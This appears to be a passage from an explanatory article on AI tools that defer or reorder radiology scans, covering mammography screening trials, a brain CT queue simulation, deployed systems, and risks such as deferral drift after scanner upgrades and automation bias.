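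Withholding 30% of calls also saves less than 70% of the reading. If the model abstained independently on each of the four findings, a radiologist would have to open 76% of the images to settle at least one finding. Someone still has to look for everything the model wasn't trained to detect, such as a broken rib.

### A novelty detector that reorders the queue

In the queue simulation by Lee and colleagues, radiologists still read every scan. The brain CT detector gave scores without uncertainty estimates, and the system moved flagged scans forward in the queue and labelled them in red. Two radiologists read 1,795 scans with and without this help, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. The researchers divided the scans into batches of about 23, each representing one queue.

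| Scans | Median wait without the detector | Median wait with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 422.5 seconds | 70.5 seconds |
| Emergencies the detector missed | 358 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Non-emergencies | 327 seconds | 365 seconds |
| False alarms | 357 seconds | 101 seconds |

The time until the radiologist reported a critical finding also fell, from 445 to 88.5 seconds for emergencies. The most urgent patients benefited most because their scans tended to have the highest scores.

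The benefit depends on the length of the queue. Each scan took about 30 seconds to read, so a batch of 23 took about 11 minutes, and no patient could gain more than that. Reordering would save almost no time in a hospital with two scans waiting, but could save much more with a backlog of several hours. In practice, scans also arrive one at a time, and phone calls interrupt radiologists. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation did not reflect this complexity.

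The study did not test whether uncertainty could help order the queue. A scan with a low score but high uncertainty could go to the middle of the queue instead of the back, which might shorten the wait for some of the missed emergencies.

### Tools in live use

The best evidence from live practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening. According to the summary in *TRUST (2026)*, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% while maintaining the cancer detection rate. Later analyses found that the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, was no worse than with standard double reading. However, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each exam, so the trial does not show that it is safe to leave exams unread.

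Germany has also introduced AI into routine screening, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Outside mammography, *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction (2023)* used records from a deployed chest X-ray aid to predict when clinicians would disagree with it. They disagreed in 6.5% of cases on average. The proposed scheme would have reduced their burden by 4.8%, far less than in the mammography simulations.

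None of these deployed tools is a novelty detector that outputs an uncertainty estimate. A hospital may be using one without having published the results, but the evidence here does not show how such a tool performs in routine clinical use.

### What can go wrong after installation

Deferred exams may come mostly from certain groups. In Verboom's study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Two radiologists would still read their exams, so the scheme might even protect them, but they would benefit less from any faster service. The risk for women whose exams the AI rarely defers is that nobody would catch a confident mistake. A hospital should compare deferral rates and misses between groups. With a novelty detector, older patients may need particular attention, since Frotscher's benchmark found more false marks on their brain scans.

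Radiologists may also read a scan differently when they know that a tool found it difficult. A simulation cannot capture this because it reuses decisions they made without that knowledge. If the knowledge makes them more suspicious, they may recall more healthy women. In Verboom's study, 62% of exams went to radiologists, so six extra recalls per 1,000 deferred exams would add almost four per 1,000 women screened. Lee and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that labels affect reading. With the detector, radiologists spent a median of 35.5 seconds on false alarms, up from 32.5, but 28 seconds on non-emergencies overall, down from 31.

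A scanner upgrade can change which scans a tool defers. Deferral also varied by data source in the chest X-ray preprint, where the model used the same entropy cutoff but withheld 16% of its calls about enlarged hearts on one dataset and 25% on another. The researchers aimed to keep the deferral rate below a default limit of 25%, but 6 of the 12 combinations of dataset and finding exceeded it, and one reached 46%.

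A fall in deferrals is more dangerous than a rise, which at least attracts attention because it gives radiologists more work. Suppose an upgrade lowers the scores in the worked example, so that 100 scans from the low band, one of them abnormal, drop below the lower cutoff. The hospital would see its radiologists reading 380 scans instead of 480, while the tool missed two abnormal scans instead of one.

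To notice this, the hospital would have to re-read a random sample of the scans the tool passed. The sample must be large because misses are rare. *TRUST* uses an exact binomial calculation to put an upper limit on the plausible cancer rate among dismissed mammograms. By the same type of calculation, a hospital would have to re-read about 3,000 passed scans and find no cancer to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The hospital would need a new sample after an upgrade to the tool.

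### What simulations leave out

In their simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. In the workflow they propose, however, radiologists would see a prefilled normal report for each exam the AI judged normal, and a warning if they were about to dismiss an exam the AI judged suspicious. Radiologists could correct the AI's mistakes, but they could also reject its correct warnings. If they looked carefully at every prefilled report, the hospital would save little work.

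*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about chest X-rays. Flagging a scan when either the AI or the doctor found something raised sensitivity to 90.0%, but lowered specificity to 90.0%, from 97.0% for the AI alone. Flagging it only when both did raised specificity to 99.5% but lowered sensitivity to 45.0%. The study combined independent decisions statistically, and it cautions that automation bias could change the results in practice.

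Old records also can't show what would have happened to a woman whom only the AI flagged for recall. The radiologists did not recall her, so she had no biopsy at the time. If she had an early cancer that went undetected throughout follow-up, the simulation counts the AI's correct warning as a false alarm.

Results may not transfer to another country either. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the Dutch numbers probably would not carry over exactly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. An exam read by AI alone would then save one human read instead of two.

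These studies mostly count exams rather than reading time, which is what hospitals pay for. Verboom says a prospective trial is needed to measure how much reading time her scheme would save. The exams left for radiologists are probably the slower ones. If they take 40 seconds each and the exams read by AI would have taken 20, having AI read 38% of exams saves only 23% of the reading time.
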